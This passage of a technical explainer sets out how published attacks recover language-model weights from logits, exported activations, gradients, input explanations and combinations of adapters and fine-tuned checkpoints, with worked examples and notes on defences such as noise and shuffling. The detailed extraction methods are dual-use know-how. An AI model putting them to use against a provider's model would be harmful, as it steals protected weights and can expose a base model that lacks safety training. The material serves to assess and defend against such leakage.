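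The adjustment to 4,096 is less well supported than the measurement, because hidden dimensions aren't always powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, and GPT-2 XL has one of 1,600. The measured 4,600 to 4,650 is safer as an upper limit, which is how Finlayson and his co-authors used it a year later. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 do, but this guess depends on the same adjustment.

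The service gave slightly different answers to the same request, apparently because it ran several copies of the model on different hardware. The researchers worked around this by using the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens to tell which copy had answered. This kind of random variation makes an attacker send more queries but gives little protection.

### Recognising a model by its scores

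Each model's logits lie in a different space, so an output can be traced to the model that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers had published versions saved during training. An output from one version fitted that version's space but not the spaces of the versions just before and after it.

Customers could use the space that a model's logits occupy to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model. If the logits change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or trained only the earlier layers. If the space changes completely, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. A low-rank change would point to an adapter, although the researchers left a method for detecting one to future work.

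Anybody who has recovered the space can invent logits that lie in it, so lying in the space is weak evidence that a model produced them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test that relies on the rescaling step before the last layer. This step gives every hidden state the same length, so the hidden states lie on a sphere, and *W* stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid where the model's logits lie. In tests on four open models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, outputs were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished a finished model from the version saved just before it.

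An attacker would also learn more about *W* from the ellipsoid. Its shape removes most of the ambiguity in *G*, leaving only an unknown rotation. In the toy model, that would be one unknown angle instead of four unknown numbers. The attacker can therefore still make progress after the rank is full, but more slowly, because determining the ellipsoid takes about *h*²/2 lists of logits instead of *h*.

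| Model | Hidden dimension | Lists needed | Cost at September 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | about $1,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 at most | 10.8 million | about $150,000 |
| A model the size of Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | about $16 million |

The last price assumes that the model costs as much to use as gpt-4-turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid is harder still, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered an ellipsoid accurately from a model with a million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. They timed the fitting for dimensions up to 256 and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they caution that this estimate is rough. They could not rule out a faster algorithm,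 which would change the conclusion.

Another possible way to find *G* relies on companies often storing weights with only 4 or 8 bits, so that each weight can take few values. Almost every wrong *G* would give weights outside the allowed values, just as requiring whole pounds ruled out most pairs of wages for Anna and Ben. Carlini and colleagues suggest this for future work and point out that the general problem is computationally hard.

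### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts. Access to those log-probabilities would have made the attack cheaper. By late 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave customers log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer accept the specific queries that the 2024 attack used.

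Hiding only the log-probabilities increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not prevent it. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best method without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they were available. Removing customers' ability to adjust scores would stop all the known methods, but many customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as making a model's output follow a required format.

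A provider could instead cap the number of scores a customer can learn for each prompt below the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues see two problems with this, both of which also arise in query auditing. If the cap depended on the hidden dimension, a customer who found the cap would learn the dimension, just as refusing a query can reveal its answer. The provider would also have to keep one count for all customers, since an attacker could open many accounts, and storing everybody's queries creates privacy risks.

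### Adding noise to the scores

Noise can hide the drop in the singular values, but only if it moves the logits out of their low-dimensional subspace. Boyle and colleagues tested several kinds of noise on Mistral-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

- Fresh noise on every answer averages out, as it does for counts. In their tests this defence weakened after about 40 repeats of each prompt.
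- Adding the same fixed list of numbers to every answer raises the rank by at most one.
- Multiplying each list of logits by a random number ruins the model's answers and does nothing to stop the attack, because a multiple of a list lies in the same space as the list.
- Sorting the noise so that the likeliest token gets the largest amount preserves the model's ranking of tokens. But the sorted noise turned out to reveal the hidden dimension by itself, without the logits.

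They settled on noise determined by a secret key and the hidden state. As in the cell key method, the noise changes with the prompt but stays the same when a request is repeated. Large enough amounts of noise concealed the hidden dimension but made the model worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 57.8%. It scored 53.7% with random noise on half the tokens and 44.8% with a constant of 3 added to a tenth of them.

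Their preferred version first applies the softplus function to the logits, which keeps them in the same order, and then adds the keyed noise. Softplus alone is no defence, since an attacker can reverse it. With random noise on a quarter of the tokens, the model scored 56.6% and withstood every attack the researchers tried. They tested only whether an attacker could find the hidden dimension, and they invite others to look for better attacks.

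This defence may suit a chatbot better than a research service. The most likely tokens keep their order, but the probabilities move much further from the true ones than with plain noise, so a researcher measuring the model's confidence would get the wrong answer. Small distortions, though, don't protect the model. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 had no meaningful effect on Carlini and colleagues' attack.

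### How much of the model this is

The last matrix of LLaMA 7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights (about 131 million), or 1.9% of the model. For LLaMA 65B the share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences from an attacker recovering this layer. The layer mainly reveals the model's width, which gives a rough idea of the total size, and it might help with later attacks.

Recovering the matrix takes as many numbers as the matrix contains. To get the last layer of LLaMA 7B, a researcher would have to export 4,096 lists of 32,000 logits, or 131 million numbers. An ordinary evaluation releases far fewer. If she runs 10,000 multiple-choice questions and exports only the logits of the four answer letters, she has 40,000 numbers, but they form a matrix of rank at most four, which is too low to reveal the hidden dimension. If she exports the complete logits for the same questions,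 she has more than enough to recover the layer. She doesn't need the tricks that OpenAI's customers needed, because a job on the weights can return the logits directly.

### Below the last layer

Even after the rank is full, each new list of logits gives the hidden state for its prompt, up to the same unknown *G*. Hidden states are the output of the layer below, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear.

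In the preprint *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that a new technique alone would not overcome this obstacle. He built a small model with a hidden dimension of 64 whose inputs used only 8 of the 64 directions. He could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix of the layer below the last without altering any output. He could also add two units that cancelled each other out. All these versions give the same outputs, so nobody can recover that layer exactly from the model's outputs.

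An attacker might not care that this result rules out an exact copy of the layer. If 1,792 weights have no effect on any output, she can fill in any values and the model will work just as well. A large model trained on varied text probably uses far more of its directions than this toy model does, which would leave fewer weights undetermined.

Some simple models can provably be learned completely from their outputs. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head, the part of a language model that decides how much weight to give each earlier token. If the inputs are lists of *d* numbers, about *d*² queries recover all of the head's parameters. Inputs of length two reduce its formula to the logistic one, which the attacker can turn into linear equations, as Tramèr and colleagues did with paid prediction services. But real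 models use many heads side by side, and the researchers showed that different parameters can then produce identical outputs. Their attacker can also input any numbers, whereas a customer can send only tokens.

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), Liu and Moitra instead learn the distribution of a model's text. Their "rank" describes how the probabilities of whole continuations depend on what came before, so a model with a small hidden dimension need not have low rank in their sense. For models that do, their algorithm needs a manageable number of queries. It produces a close imitation of the model's output, not its weights, although *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes this as inferring the parameters of a proprietary model.

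## Recovering inner layers from activations and gradients

Customers of a commercial model get only its final scores, and the non-linear steps between layers make it hard to work backwards from those scores. A researcher whose code runs on the model's own machine can also save the activations between layers. Anyone who has both a layer's inputs and its outputs can solve for its weights without knowing anything about the rest of the model.

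### Two pairs for a small layer

The layer from the payroll example, *y* = *Wx*, has secret weights of 20 and 30 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. Suppose a job exports two pairs of activations.

| Pair | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20 | 800, 50 |
| B | 10, 10 | 500, 30 |

Subtracting B from A leaves an input of (0, 10) and an output of (300, 20). Only the second input differs, so the second column of *W* is (30, 2). That column contributes (300, 20) to B's output. The remaining (200, 10) comes from the first input, so the first column is (20, 1).

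For a layer with *n* inputs, the reader needs *n* pairs whose inputs are linearly independent. She writes the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*. Then *Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹. She needs *n* pairs however many outputs the layer has, because every row of *W* multiplies the same inputs.

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. A typical block might start with a matrix of this kind that turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 and so has 67.1 million weights. To recover it, a reader needs 4,096 pairs, one for each token in roughly 3,000 words of text. Each pair holds 20,480 numbers, so she needs 83.9 million numbers in total, 1.25 times as many as the matrix contains. A matrix that turns the 16,384 numbers back into 4,096 is the same size, but recovering it takes 16,384 pairs because it has more inputs.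 Those pairs hold five times as many numbers as the matrix.

Suppose a researcher exports the activations of a million tokens at one point in the model where the width is 4,096. This gives her 4.1 billion numbers, 61 times as many as the matrix contains, but she cannot solve for any of the weights because she has only the layer's inputs or only its outputs, and she needs both.

### What prevents recovery

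Inputs alone are consistent with any matrix, but another release may contain the matching outputs. For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each block adds its output to it. Subtracting the stream before a block from the stream after it gives the block's output. If one project exports the stream before a feed-forward block and another exports the stream after it, for the same public test questions, a reader with both files has the block's inputs and can compute its outputs. This is differencing again, and a reviewer who sees only one project would miss it. If the two projects used different texts, the reader could not match the inputs with the outputs.

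Recovery also fails if the inputs do not vary enough. If the small layer's two inputs had been (10, 10) and (20, 20), the reader would have learned only that the first row of *W* adds up to 50 and the second to 3. Real activations can also leave some directions unused, as GPT-2 Small's final hidden states do. The reader then can't recover what the matrix does in those directions, but she doesn't need it to run the model on similar text.

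A non-linear step between the saved input and the saved output removes some of the equations. ReLU, the simplest such step, replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive output still gives an exact equation, but a zero shows only that the sum was not positive. To recover one unit's weights, the reader needs 4,096 tokens for which that unit is active. If it is active for 1% of tokens, she needs about 410,000 in total, so the million tokens would be enough. She can avoid the problem if the job saves the numbers just before the non-linear step.

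The effect of rounding depends on the inputs. Suppose a job rounds the small layer's outputs to whole numbers. With inputs (10, 10) and (10, 20), the first output rises from 500 to 800, and the reader can place the weight of 30 between 29.9 and 30.1. With inputs (10, 20) and (10, 20.1), it rises from 800 to 803, and she can only place the weight between 20 and 40. Nearly identical inputs make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data become large errors in the answer.

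Averaging protects a purely linear layer only if few averages are released. The average output is *W* times the average input, so a pair of averages gives an equation as exact as a pair for one token. Even if every average covered a million tokens, 4,096 suitable pairs would still determine the matrix. If there is a non-linear step between the input and the output, averaging itself does help, because the average input no longer determines the average output.

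### An attack on split inference

Customers sometimes receive activations because a service shares the computation with them. In private inference, a customer wants to hide her text from the company, and the company wants to hide its weights from her. Running the whole model under encryption achieves both but is slow, and the non-linear steps take 75% to 90% of the time. Some systems therefore encrypt only the linear layers and let the customer's machine do the non-linear steps on unencrypted numbers. The customer can then see the inputs and outputs of each linear layer. Designers first tried to protect the weights with methods such as query limits, but these proved insufficient. Later systems shuffle the activations into a different random order for each request.

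Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed how to defeat the shuffling. They assumed that the customer sends the same prompt many times. The encrypted arithmetic makes small random rounding errors, so the activations differ from one run to the next by about four millionths at the usual precision. Two shuffled lists contain almost the same numbers in different orders, so the customer can match each number with the closest one in the other list. At least 97% of the matches were correct. The customer still does not know the original order, so the weights she solves for have their rows and columns shuffled, but the recovered model still works as long as neighbouring layers use the same order.

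The attack used 32,768 requests for Pythia-70M and about 49,000 for GPT-2, sixteen times the width of each model's widest layer. (The paper gives 49,512 for GPT-2, but sixteen times 3,072 is 49,152.) Each request returns one list for every layer, so the customer collects data for all layers at once. Li and colleagues estimate the cost at commercial prices to be under a dollar per model.

They then measured how well the stolen models predicted text. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better.

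| Version of the model | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen, then fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The stolen copies were much worse than the originals until the researchers trained them for up to six more minutes. This makes the theft more valuable, since six minutes of training from random weights would produce nothing useful. The last row shows that the trained copies behave like the originals, but not that the extra training brought their weights closer.

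I think this experiment understates what ordinary exports of activations could reveal. The customer has to send nearly identical inputs to undo the shuffling, which makes the equations ill-conditioned. Li and colleagues had to discard the least reliable directions in the data to get usable answers. A researcher who exports unshuffled activations for varied text would have no shuffling to undo and would avoid the ill-conditioned equations. But both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues say that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow.

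### Gated feed-forward blocks

Many current language models use a feed-forward block in which each unit multiplies two sums together:

*y* = *W*ₒ(σ(*W*g*x*) ⊙ *W*u*x*).

Here σ is a smooth non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first sum acts as a gate on the second. Someone who sees only *x* and *y* can't solve for the three matrices with linear algebra, because the unknowns multiply each other.

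Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered such blocks approximately by feeding any numbers they chose directly into a block and reading its output. The attack first measures how the output curves as the input changes, using groups of four slightly different inputs. Each unit affects this curvature in a characteristic way, so a search through the measurements finds the direction of each unit's gate weights, but not its sign.

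The attacker can find the direction of a unit's gate weights by comparing the answers for an input *x* and its negative, −*x*. Suppose that for *x* the unit's gate sum is 2, its other sum is 3 and its output weight is 1. With σ as SiLU, the usual choice, the unit contributes 5.285 for *x* and 0.715 for −*x*. If the gate weights pointed the other way, it would contribute −0.715 for *x* and −5.285 for −*x*. The difference between the two answers is 4.57 either way, so the attacker can use differences to work out the sizes of the weights before she knows their direction. The sum of the two answers is 6 in the first case and −6 in the second, so its sign then gives the direction.

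Shi and Fu tested the attack on blocks from three small open models.

- In Qwen3-0.6B they recovered six blocks, covering all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The typical error in the block's output was below one part in 100,000.
- In Llama-3.2-1B they found the gate directions of all 8,192 units in one block, but only for 256 of its 2,048 inputs.
- In Gemma-3-1B they covered every input and output of one block, with a typical error of 0.5%.

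These figures come from blocks run at 64-bit precision. Companies usually run models at 16 bits or fewer. When the researchers ran a Qwen block at 16 bits, the typical error rose to 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights exactly matched the stored ones. The researchers also failed to recover some of the gate directions.

The method took about 28.5 million queries to recover a full-width Qwen block. Each answer gave 128 numbers, so the attacker collected more than 500 numbers for every weight recovered. If the job had saved the gate sums before the non-linear step, 1,024 ordinary tokens would have been enough to determine the whole gate matrix. A reviewer who lets a researcher save "the activations of the feed-forward block" should therefore ask which activations the researcher means.

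The attack also needs inputs that ordinary text never produces, such as a list of activations and its exact negative. Chatbot customers can't supply these, and Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from a model's final outputs remains unsolved. But interpretability researchers often replace or change activations in the middle of a model to see what happens, and code that can do this for any input and save the result provides the access the attack needs.

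### Which research results come closest

Research results differ in how much they reveal about a model's weights, and a larger file does not always reveal more. The table ranks common results from least to most revealing for a model of width 4,096.

| Result | Numbers in it | What it shows about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plots and probe scores | Tens to thousands | Almost nothing |
| One probe or steering vector | 4,096 | One direction at one point in the model |
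| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 537 million | The directions that activations use at one point |
| Activations of a million tokens at one point | 4.1 billion | The same, in full detail |
| Transcoder with 65,536 features | 537 million | An imitation of a feed-forward block |
| Inputs and outputs of one matrix for 4,096 tokens | 84 million | The matrix itself |

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. Its scores measure how often it was right. The probe consists of 4,096 weights, which are not the model's weights.

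Researchers can push a model towards some behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations. They often calculate this vector by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another. One vector is harmless, but if a researcher calculates vectors from the same prompts on both sides of a linear layer, the output vector equals *W* times the input vector. Each such pair is another that the reader can use to solve for *W*. She would need 4,096 independent pairs, far more than most projects would produce.

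A sparse autoencoder is a pair of matrices trained to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. It can contain eight times as many numbers as the 67.1-million-weight matrix and still not show how any layer turns its input into its output. An attacker would mostly learn from it which directions matter, which could help her choose inputs for another attack.

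A transcoder looks similar, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it approximates the block. By itself, this imitates the block without recovering its weights. However, someone with a transcoder for every layer could replace all the feed-forward blocks with working substitutes, and would be missing only the attention and a few smaller parts. They could also query a transcoder without limit instead of the real block, though their errors would be at least as large as the transcoder's. This makes a full set of transcoders the most sensitive result that researchers publish as finished work. I would rank the raw pairs above them only because the pairs give the exact matrix.

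### Gradients of the weights

Some research needs the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, for example to find out which training examples influenced an answer. For one matrix and one token, the gradient's entry in row *i* and column *j* is *δ*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, where *x*ⱼ is the matrix's *j*-th input and *δ*ᵢ, the error signal, measures how much the loss would change if the matrix's *i*-th output changed slightly.

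If the input of the small layer is (10, 20) and the error signal is (0.5, −3), the gradient is

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| Second output | −3 × 10 = −30 | −3 × 20 = −60 |

Every row of the table is a multiple of the input, so a reader can tell that the second input value was twice the first. Every column is a multiple of the error signal. She can therefore recover both the input and the error signal, up to one unknown scale factor, even though the weights 20, 30, 1 and 2 are not in the table.

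The weights come in when she compares neighbouring layers. Training software calculates error signals backwards from the end of the model. The signal at a matrix's input is the signal at its output multiplied by the same weights, this time added up along the columns. With the error signal (0.5, −3) at the output of the small layer, the signal at its input is

0.5 × 20 − 3 × 1 = 7 and 0.5 × 30 − 3 × 2 = 9.

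Suppose a second token has signals (1, 0) at the output and (20, 30) at the input. The input signal is then the first row of *W*. Putting 20 and 30 into the equations for the first token gives the second row, 1 and 2. The reader needs as many independent tokens as the layer has outputs, rather than inputs. If she knows the signals only up to a scale, each token adds one more unknown, but a large layer gives more than enough equations to recover the matrix up to its overall scale. If a ReLU sits between two matrices, the signal is zero for inactive units, so she has to collect more tokens.

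At the end of a language model, she can calculate the error signal from the published probabilities, without a gradient. With the usual training loss, the error signal for each token is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if it is the correct token.

Most exported gradients are sums over many tokens. The gradient for a text of 1,000 tokens is the sum of 1,000 products, which a reader usually cannot separate. As with tables of pay, the sum protects its parts only until someone asks for a smaller group, and a researcher who may choose the texts can ask for the gradient of a one-token prompt. Fine-tuning also adds many gradients together, so a fine-tuned model contains a mixture of the same products.

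These results come from exact algebra, not from a measured attack on a language model. They put a file of weight gradients for single tokens near the top of the ranking, close to pairs of inputs and outputs. The size of a gradient, which many researchers plot during training, is a single number, so it belongs at the bottom.

### Gradients of the input

Companies sometimes explain a model's decision by showing which parts of the input mattered most. They usually do this by calculating the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *w·x*, this gradient is *w*, so a single explanation reveals the whole model.

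Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that input gradients also reveal a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take a network with two units:

*f*(*x*) = 3 × max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + 2 × max(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 0).

At the input (2, 1), both units are active and the gradient is (5, −1). At (1, 2), the first unit is inactive and the gradient is (2, 2). The difference, (3, −3), is the first unit's weights multiplied by its output weight. The gradient changes only when the input crosses a unit's boundary. The attacker picks a random line through the input space, repeatedly halves intervals on it to find where the gradient changes, and recovers one unit from each change.

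She still has to find which side of its boundary each unit is active on. A unit computing 3 × max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0) would produce the same change in the gradient. The two possibilities give different values of *f*, so she can determine the active sides of all the units together by solving a set of linear equations in the ordinary outputs.

For a network with *h* hidden units, the method needs a number of queries proportional to *h* log *h*, however many inputs the network has. An ordinary query returns only one number, so any method that uses ordinary queries needs at least on the order of *d* × *h* of them, where *d* is the number of inputs. The theorem requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it does not cover networks with more hidden units than inputs, which include most feed-forward blocks in language models.

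For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. The table gives the approximate number of queries needed to make a good copy of an image classifier, judged by the copy's accuracy on new images.

| Original model | With gradients | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
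| The same design, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, colour photographs | about a tenth as many as with outputs only | |

The advantage shrank as the models became more complex. Only the first row shows weight recovery, and the others show imitation. The comparison also counts queries rather than the numbers they return. A gradient for a digit has at least 784 entries, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. If an ordinary answer has a score for each of the ten digits, 1,000 answers contain 10,000 numbers. By that count, the gradients saved the attacker little in the first row. A limit on requests would not account for how many numbers each one returns.

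Some explanation tools average the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. Milli and colleagues found that these averaged gradients were practically as useful to the attacker as the raw ones.

### Recovering ReLU networks from their answers

An attacker without gradients can estimate them by changing the input slightly and seeing how much the output changes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses this to recover networks from their outputs. It treats the problem like breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key and each query as a message the attacker chooses.

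In the network with two units, the input (1, 1) lies exactly on the first unit's boundary. If the attacker raises *x*₁ from there, the output rises at a rate of 5, and if she lowers *x*₁, it falls at a rate of 2, so the slope changes by 3. Along *x*₂ the change is also 3, so the unit's two weights are equal in size. If she raises both together, the slope doesn't change, so the weights cancel, which means they have opposite signs. She repeats this for every input coordinate and every unit. Once she knows the first layer, she can calculate its output for any input and use the same method on the second.

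Deeper layers are harder to recover because an attacker can't choose their inputs freely. An inactive unit in the first layer passes on a zero, which hides the weights attached to it. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), which attacks a published defence, describes collecting several boundary points for the same unit, each revealing a different subset of its weights, and combining them. This sometimes fails. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports weights that affect the network's output but that its attack could not reach, and collecting more boundary points did not reduce their number. Its measure of coverage ranged from 71% to 92%.

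Later work removed some of the limits of the 2020 attack. That attack's computing time grew exponentially with the number of units, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presented a method that avoids this. Carlini and colleagues had also said that returning only the most likely label, without scores, would easily defeat their method. Attacks that need only labels appeared a few years later, starting with *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). An attacker who sees only "cat" or "dog" can still look for the boundary between the two answers, which bends wherever a unit switches on or off.

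In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) claim the first complete attack of this kind on trained networks with several hidden layers. Earlier work had either demonstrated the hardest step with access to the network's internal state or run the complete attack only on a network with specially constructed weights.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest network | Result |
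|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact scores | 100,480 weights, 1 hidden layer | Nearly exact copy after about 3 million queries |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction*, 2023 | Exact scores | 1.2 million weights, 8 hidden layers | New steps took 30 minutes on 256 processor cores |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction*, 2024 | Labels | About 100,000 weights | Several hours on one core |
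| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 units, trained | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |

The last network is far smaller than the others because the attack had to work from start to finish without help. Claims in this field often depend on such help. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, for example, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) state that their experiments give the attacker access to gradients, hidden activations and the original's weights. Ito and colleagues tested agreement on random inputs, so the rate might be different on real images.

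Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's design, although *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops that requirement. The need for high-precision arithmetic is harder to remove. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which tries to extract weights by measuring a chip's power use, notes that the fast query attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks. It therefore rules them out for its own targets, which are convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic.

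### From small networks to a large transformer

In their 2024 paper on OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the ReLU attacks do not work on commercial language models. Customers can send only tokens, so they cannot change an input slightly. The models use smoother functions than ReLU, contain attention and other parts that the attacks can't handle, and are thousands of times larger than any network recovered so far. The services that run them also return scores with limited precision.

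These obstacles are serious for a customer, but several of them disappear for someone who runs code on the weights. Her code can feed any list of numbers into a layer and save the output at full machine precision. It can also run one matrix at a time, so the non-linear function that follows and the way the parts fit together don't matter. Attention is also mostly made of matrices, and Li and colleagues solved for those in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 along with the rest. With exact numbers, the linear solution provably works at any size, and solving for a matrix with 4,096 inputs is a routine calculation.

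Nobody has shown the whole procedure on a large transformer. The largest language model whose inner layers were rebuilt from activations in these experiments is GPT-2, which has roughly 124 million weights in its smallest version, and the copy needed further training. Shi and Fu worked on single blocks of models with around a billion weights or fewer. The recovered weights might be less accurate in a large model, where activations have only 16 bits of precision and hardly vary in some directions. Small errors in each of 80 layers could also add up until the model produces nonsense, although a thief could probably correct much of this with more training, as Li and colleagues did.

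No one has yet demonstrated recovering every matrix in a model from exported activations, but that is little reassurance. A researcher could already test it on an open model by exporting 16-bit activations for ordinary text, solving for every matrix and comparing the results with the published weights. Until someone does, a reviewer can safely assume only that the activations entering and leaving a matrix reveal most of it when they cover more tokens than the matrix has input dimensions.

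## Recovering a base model from its fine-tuned versions

Some researchers want to change a model as well as measure it, and the result they ask to take away then consists of weights. Suppose a developer lets outside researchers fine-tune a secret base model in a gated environment by sending in code and training data. A researcher could ask for the result as an adapter, a merged checkpoint or both, and these options differ greatly in how much they reveal about the base model.

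### An adapter, a merged checkpoint, and both

LoRA keeps the base matrix *W* fixed and trains only the adapter's two matrices, *B* and *A*. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the changed matrix is

*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *r* is the adapter's rank and *α* is a setting that controls how strongly the adapter acts. The rank is typically between 1 and 64.

The payroll layer has secret weights of 20 and 30 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. In this example, *B* is the column (2, 1), *A* is the row (1, 3), and *α*/*r* is 1.

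| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, *BA* | 2, 6 | 1, 3 |
| Merged checkpoint, *W* + *BA* | 22, 36 | 2, 5 |
| Merged checkpoint minus adapter | 20, 30 | 1, 2 |

The adapter alone is consistent with any base matrix, because it doesn't contain *W*, and the merged checkpoint alone doesn't show how much of the 22 came from the base. A reader with both can recover every base weight by subtracting the adapter's contribution from the merged weights. This is the same calculation that exposed the highest earner in the village, with matrices in place of totals. The reader also needs *α*/*r*, a single number that the adapter's settings file normally records.

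Any two of the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and the difference between them determine the third. *PHLoRA* (2025) subtracts a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and factors the difference into new low-rank matrices *B* and *A*, without using any training data.

### A merged checkpoint is already the model

If the developer is trying to keep the model itself secret, that secret is lost as soon as a merged checkpoint gets out. A thief can run the checkpoint the same day, without solving for *W*. The layers that the researcher did not fine-tune are in the file unchanged, and the fine-tuned layers differ only slightly from the originals. In tests on Mistral-7B, the difference was typically between 0.00001 and 0.00005 per weight.

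Exact recovery of *W* matters in a narrower case, where a developer publishes fine-tuned versions on purpose but keeps the base private, usually because the base has had no safety training. An adapter can then make recovery possible long after a reviewer approved its export. Suppose a team exports an adapter that makes the model better at chemistry, and a year later the developer likes the result and publishes the merged model. Anyone with both files can subtract the adapter's changes from the merged weights to get the base.

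### Several merged versions and no adapters

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover the base weights without the adapters if she has several merged versions of the same base. Version *i* of a layer is *W* + *M*ᵢ, where *W* is the same in every version and *M*ᵢ is a low-rank matrix that differs between versions. The attacker looks for one shared matrix and one low-rank change per version whose sums are as close as possible to the versions she has. She treats each layer separately and doesn't need to run the model.

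Solving for everything at once is hard, but each half of the problem is easy when the other half is fixed. The method, which Horwitz and colleagues call Spectral DeTuning, goes back and forth:

1. Take the average of all the versions as a first guess at *W*.
2. Subtract the guess from each version. Use a singular value decomposition to keep only the *r* largest patterns in what remains, and treat those as that version's adapter.
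3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its version, and average the results to get a better guess at *W*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a secret 3 × 3 matrix has 4, 5 and 7 on its diagonal, and three rank-one adapters each add 9 to a different diagonal entry. The table omits the other six weights because they are the same in every version.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
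|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Version 2 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Version 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| First guess (average) | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| After one round | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| After two rounds | 4.33 | 5.33 | 7.33 |
| After three rounds | 4.11 | 5.11 | 7.11 |
| Secret base | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Subtracting the first guess from version 1 leaves 6, −3 and −3. The 6 is the largest pattern, so the attacker removes it from version 1 and gets 7, 5 and 7. The same step turns the other two versions into 4, 8, 7 and 4, 5, 10. The average of the three results is the second guess. The error starts at 3 and shrinks to a third of its size in each round.

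A reader could solve this example by eye, because each weight is unchanged in two of the three versions. Real adapters alter every weight in a matrix, but the decomposition finds the largest pattern even when it is spread across the whole matrix.

Two versions would not have been enough, because versions 1 and 2 fit both a base of 4, 5 and 7 with adapters that add 9 and a base of 13, 14 and 7 with adapters that subtract 9. The third version rules out the second base. In exact arithmetic, three versions determine *W* if their adapters change it in unrelated directions and the three ranks together don't exceed the width of the matrix. Any pattern shared by the difference between versions 1 and 2 and the difference between versions 1 and 3 must then come from the first adapter.

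### Finding the rank

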